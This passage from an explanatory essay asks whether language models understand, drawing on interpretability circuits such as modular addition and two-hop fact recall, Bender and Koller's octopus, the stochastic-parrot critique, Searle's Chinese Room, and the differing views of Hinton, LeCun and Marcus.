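summed over five values of k, the number of times that counting to 113 goes around the circle. For c = 13 every term equals 1. With k = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, which is too close to be safe. A faster circle, say k = 20, lowers that to 0.44 but gives 0.998 to 109, another wrong answer. At k = 1, however, 109 scores only 0.59. Over the two circles together, 13 scores 2, 109 scores 1.58 and 14 scores 1.44, so the right answer stands out.

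This replaces a table of 12,769 sums with one method that works for all of them. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the method meets most of the conditions philosophers have proposed for explanatory understanding, because it rests on true geometric relations, unifies many facts and extends to new ones.

### Do the known circuits meet this standard?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, it met the requirements for the lower two kinds of understanding. It had features for Texas, and the swap with California showed the model was using them. The link from Texas to Austin is a fact about the world. Keller and Eisenmann describe the process as two-step symbolic reasoning. If a model reaches 1964 through Michelle in the same way, it would also meet the requirements, but a model that had only associated "Barack" with "1964" would not.

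The third kind is harder to find in two-hop answers. Beckmann and Queloz exclude from it the induction head, a common circuit that continues repeated text. If "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier and "Michael" appears again, the circuit finds the word after the earlier "Michael" and copies it. It works with any words, but it doesn't connect facts.

Wang and colleagues' two-stage circuit falls between the induction head and the adding circuit. It replaces memorized answers with a method, but it still has to store every fact, since a model can't deduce Michelle's birth year from any principle. In the standard model, the method also failed on facts that had never appeared in a composed question, so it lacks the scope that Beckmann and Queloz praise in the adding circuit, though a looped model comes closer.

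The arithmetic of large models is less tidy. Asked for 36 + 59, Claude estimates that the sum is near 92, separately calculates that it ends in 5, and combines the two results to get 95. Beckmann and Queloz call this coexistence of good and bad methods a "motley mix". In one study they describe, a model had a circuit for judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but other parts of the model often overrode it when the premises were implausible. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument if one premise was "all vegetations are institutions".

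The adding network is a problem for their standard, too. It can't say what addition is. Nothing in its training would let it divide by 114 instead, so by Woodward's criterion it fails on the simplest "what if" question. Mancoridis and colleagues' models had the opposite weakness, since they could define a concept but not use it reliably. Few people would say that either fully understands, so a compact circuit is probably only part of what we expect from someone who has grasped a principle.

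Beckmann and Queloz accept some of this. They say such a circuit has "crystallized" understanding, which they distinguish from the "fluid" ability to find a new principle when a problem requires one. They thought the models of the time were weak at finding new principles, citing the ARC puzzles. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since made it harder to claim that models are generally weak at this.

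### Words without the world

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that no system can learn meaning from text alone, however it organizes what it learns. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is extremely good at statistics but has never seen the land taps the cable. After studying the messages, it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them.

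The octopus handles small talk well. Then the other islander describes a new kind of coconut catapult and asks how it worked out, and later writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts, sticks or bears are. It can produce sentences like those it has intercepted, but Bender and Koller say it can't work out helpful advice.

This argument combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about meaning. The prediction has held up poorly. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, which replied with nonsense, but later models give usable advice in such situations. Those models learned from far richer text than a few islanders' messages, including plenty about bears, so their success suggests that enough text can make up for a good deal of missing experience.

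Combining facts and patterns doesn't fully make up for a lack of experience. Keller and Eisenmann describe tests in which a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that someone who reads the label will expect chocolate, but often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. We would expect this mistake from a system that has never seen anything. People learn from experience that they can see into a transparent bag. When other researchers told models this in a sentence, the models corrected many of these errors.

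The claim about meaning doesn't depend on what models can do. Its best-known version is in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, a paper largely about the costs and risks of large models. They describe a language model as a stochastic parrot, which strings together pieces of language according to how often they go together, "without any reference to meaning", while human readers supply the sense. Keller and Eisenmann reply that a simple training goal doesn't imply simple processing. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form friendships. The Texas swap and Othello-GPT support this reply, because they suggest that models track more than which words go together. But Bender and her colleagues could accept both results and still say that nothing connects the model's "Texas" to the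 actual state.

One philosophical theory of reference holds that we can use the name "Napoleon" to refer to a man we never met because a chain of speakers and writers links us to people who did. Chen and colleagues describe the view that language models belong to the same chain, since people wrote the text they were trained on. Critics answer that a speaker also needs senses and a body, or an intention to communicate.

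Most people who know that Michelle Obama was born in 1964 also learned it by reading. If reading is enough for them, a lack of direct contact with her can't disqualify the model. The critics' point is stronger for "born" and "wife", which people connect with births and marriages in their own lives. Someone who thinks understanding requires grounding could therefore accept that a model refers to Michelle and still deny that it understands what being born is.

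### The Chinese Room

John Searle's 1980 thought experiment is meant to show that no computer program could understand language. In it, someone who knows no Chinese is locked in a room with a book of instructions. When messages in Chinese come in, the person matches the symbols by following the instructions and sends back suitable replies. People outside believe they are talking with a Chinese speaker, but the person inside doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position because it only handles symbols according to their shapes.

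Suppose somebody sends in the Barack question in Chinese, and the instructions describe a transformer's calculations. After many years of multiplication, the person following them produces "1964". Along the way, they write down the numbers that encode Michelle without knowing that those numbers relate to her.

The usual reply is that the person is only one component, and the understanding may belong to the whole system of person, book and notes. We don't expect a single neuron to understand English either. Searle answered that the person could memorize the book and do all the work in their head. They would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say Searle assumes what he needs to prove, since a system inside someone's head might understand things that the person doesn't.

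The argument covers every possible program, so it doesn't depend on how a model combines facts. It applies equally to a remembered association, a perfect two-stage circuit, and a program that simulates a human brain. Evidence from inside models therefore can't count for or against it. Someone who finds it convincing has a reason to deny that any computer understands, but that reason applies no more to language models than to other programs.

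Part of the appeal of the Chinese room argument may come from experience. A Chinese speaker who reads a message feels a recognition that the person in the room lacks. Chen and colleagues discuss the view that some understanding requires this kind of feeling. For example, a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that her daughter hasn't felt it, even if she knows the word. The view is more plausible for love or grief than for a fact such as the birth year of somebody's wife. People also often feel that they understand something when they don't, so the feeling can't be sufficient for understanding, and there is no accepted way to look for it in a machine.

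### Who holds which view

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, is the best-known defender of the view that models understand. In an October 2023 interview with the American television programme *60 Minutes*, he argued that a system has to understand a sentence to predict its next word really well. Bender still rejects this. Her 2025 book with Alex Hanna, *The AI Con*, describes chatbots as machines for extruding synthetic text.

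Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton, takes a middle position. In a 2022 essay, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning accepted that language models have a shallow kind of understanding but argued that training on language alone will never produce the human kind. Tenenbaum (2026) agrees in *Language Is Not All You Need* that there is far more to intelligence than language. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus bases his scepticism mainly on the mistakes that language models make. He and Ernest Davis published collections of these mistakes in 2020 and 2023, and in June 2025 he presented Apple's Tower of Hanoi results as a possible "knockout blow" to language models.

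Some recent philosophical work treats understanding as a matter of degree. Freeborn (2026) holds in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a system understands something if it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, keeps a stable connection to its subject, and predicts reliably. He thinks deep learning systems often achieve this but fall short of scientific understanding, partly because they only weakly unify what they know. Keller and Eisenmann also treat cognitive abilities as matters of degree. They object when critics infer from a failed puzzle that a model can't reason at all, though by the same standard, solving a puzzle doesn't show that a model reasons as people do.

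### Disputes about facts and disputes about a word

Suppose researchers traced every step of a future model and found that it always identifies the wife first and then looks up her birth year, for obscure couples as well as famous ones. Marcus would find fewer mistakes, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's followers would want to know whether the model had learned a classical system of parts and rules. Experiments can narrow these disagreements because they are about facts.

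Searle's argument would be unaffected, and Bender could still ask what connects the word "born" to births. Hinton could reply that the model does everything that understanding is for. All three could accept the measurements and still disagree about which of several real properties should be called "understanding", or about whether the word implies something, such as experience, that nobody knows how to measure.

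The choice of word still matters in practice because people draw conclusions from it. We trust someone who understands a subject to handle new cases, including ones that look familiar but aren't. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a model's successes don't justify the same trust, since even a wide range of right answers can come from many shallow rules. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, solved nearly all the familiar riddles but missed most of the altered ones.
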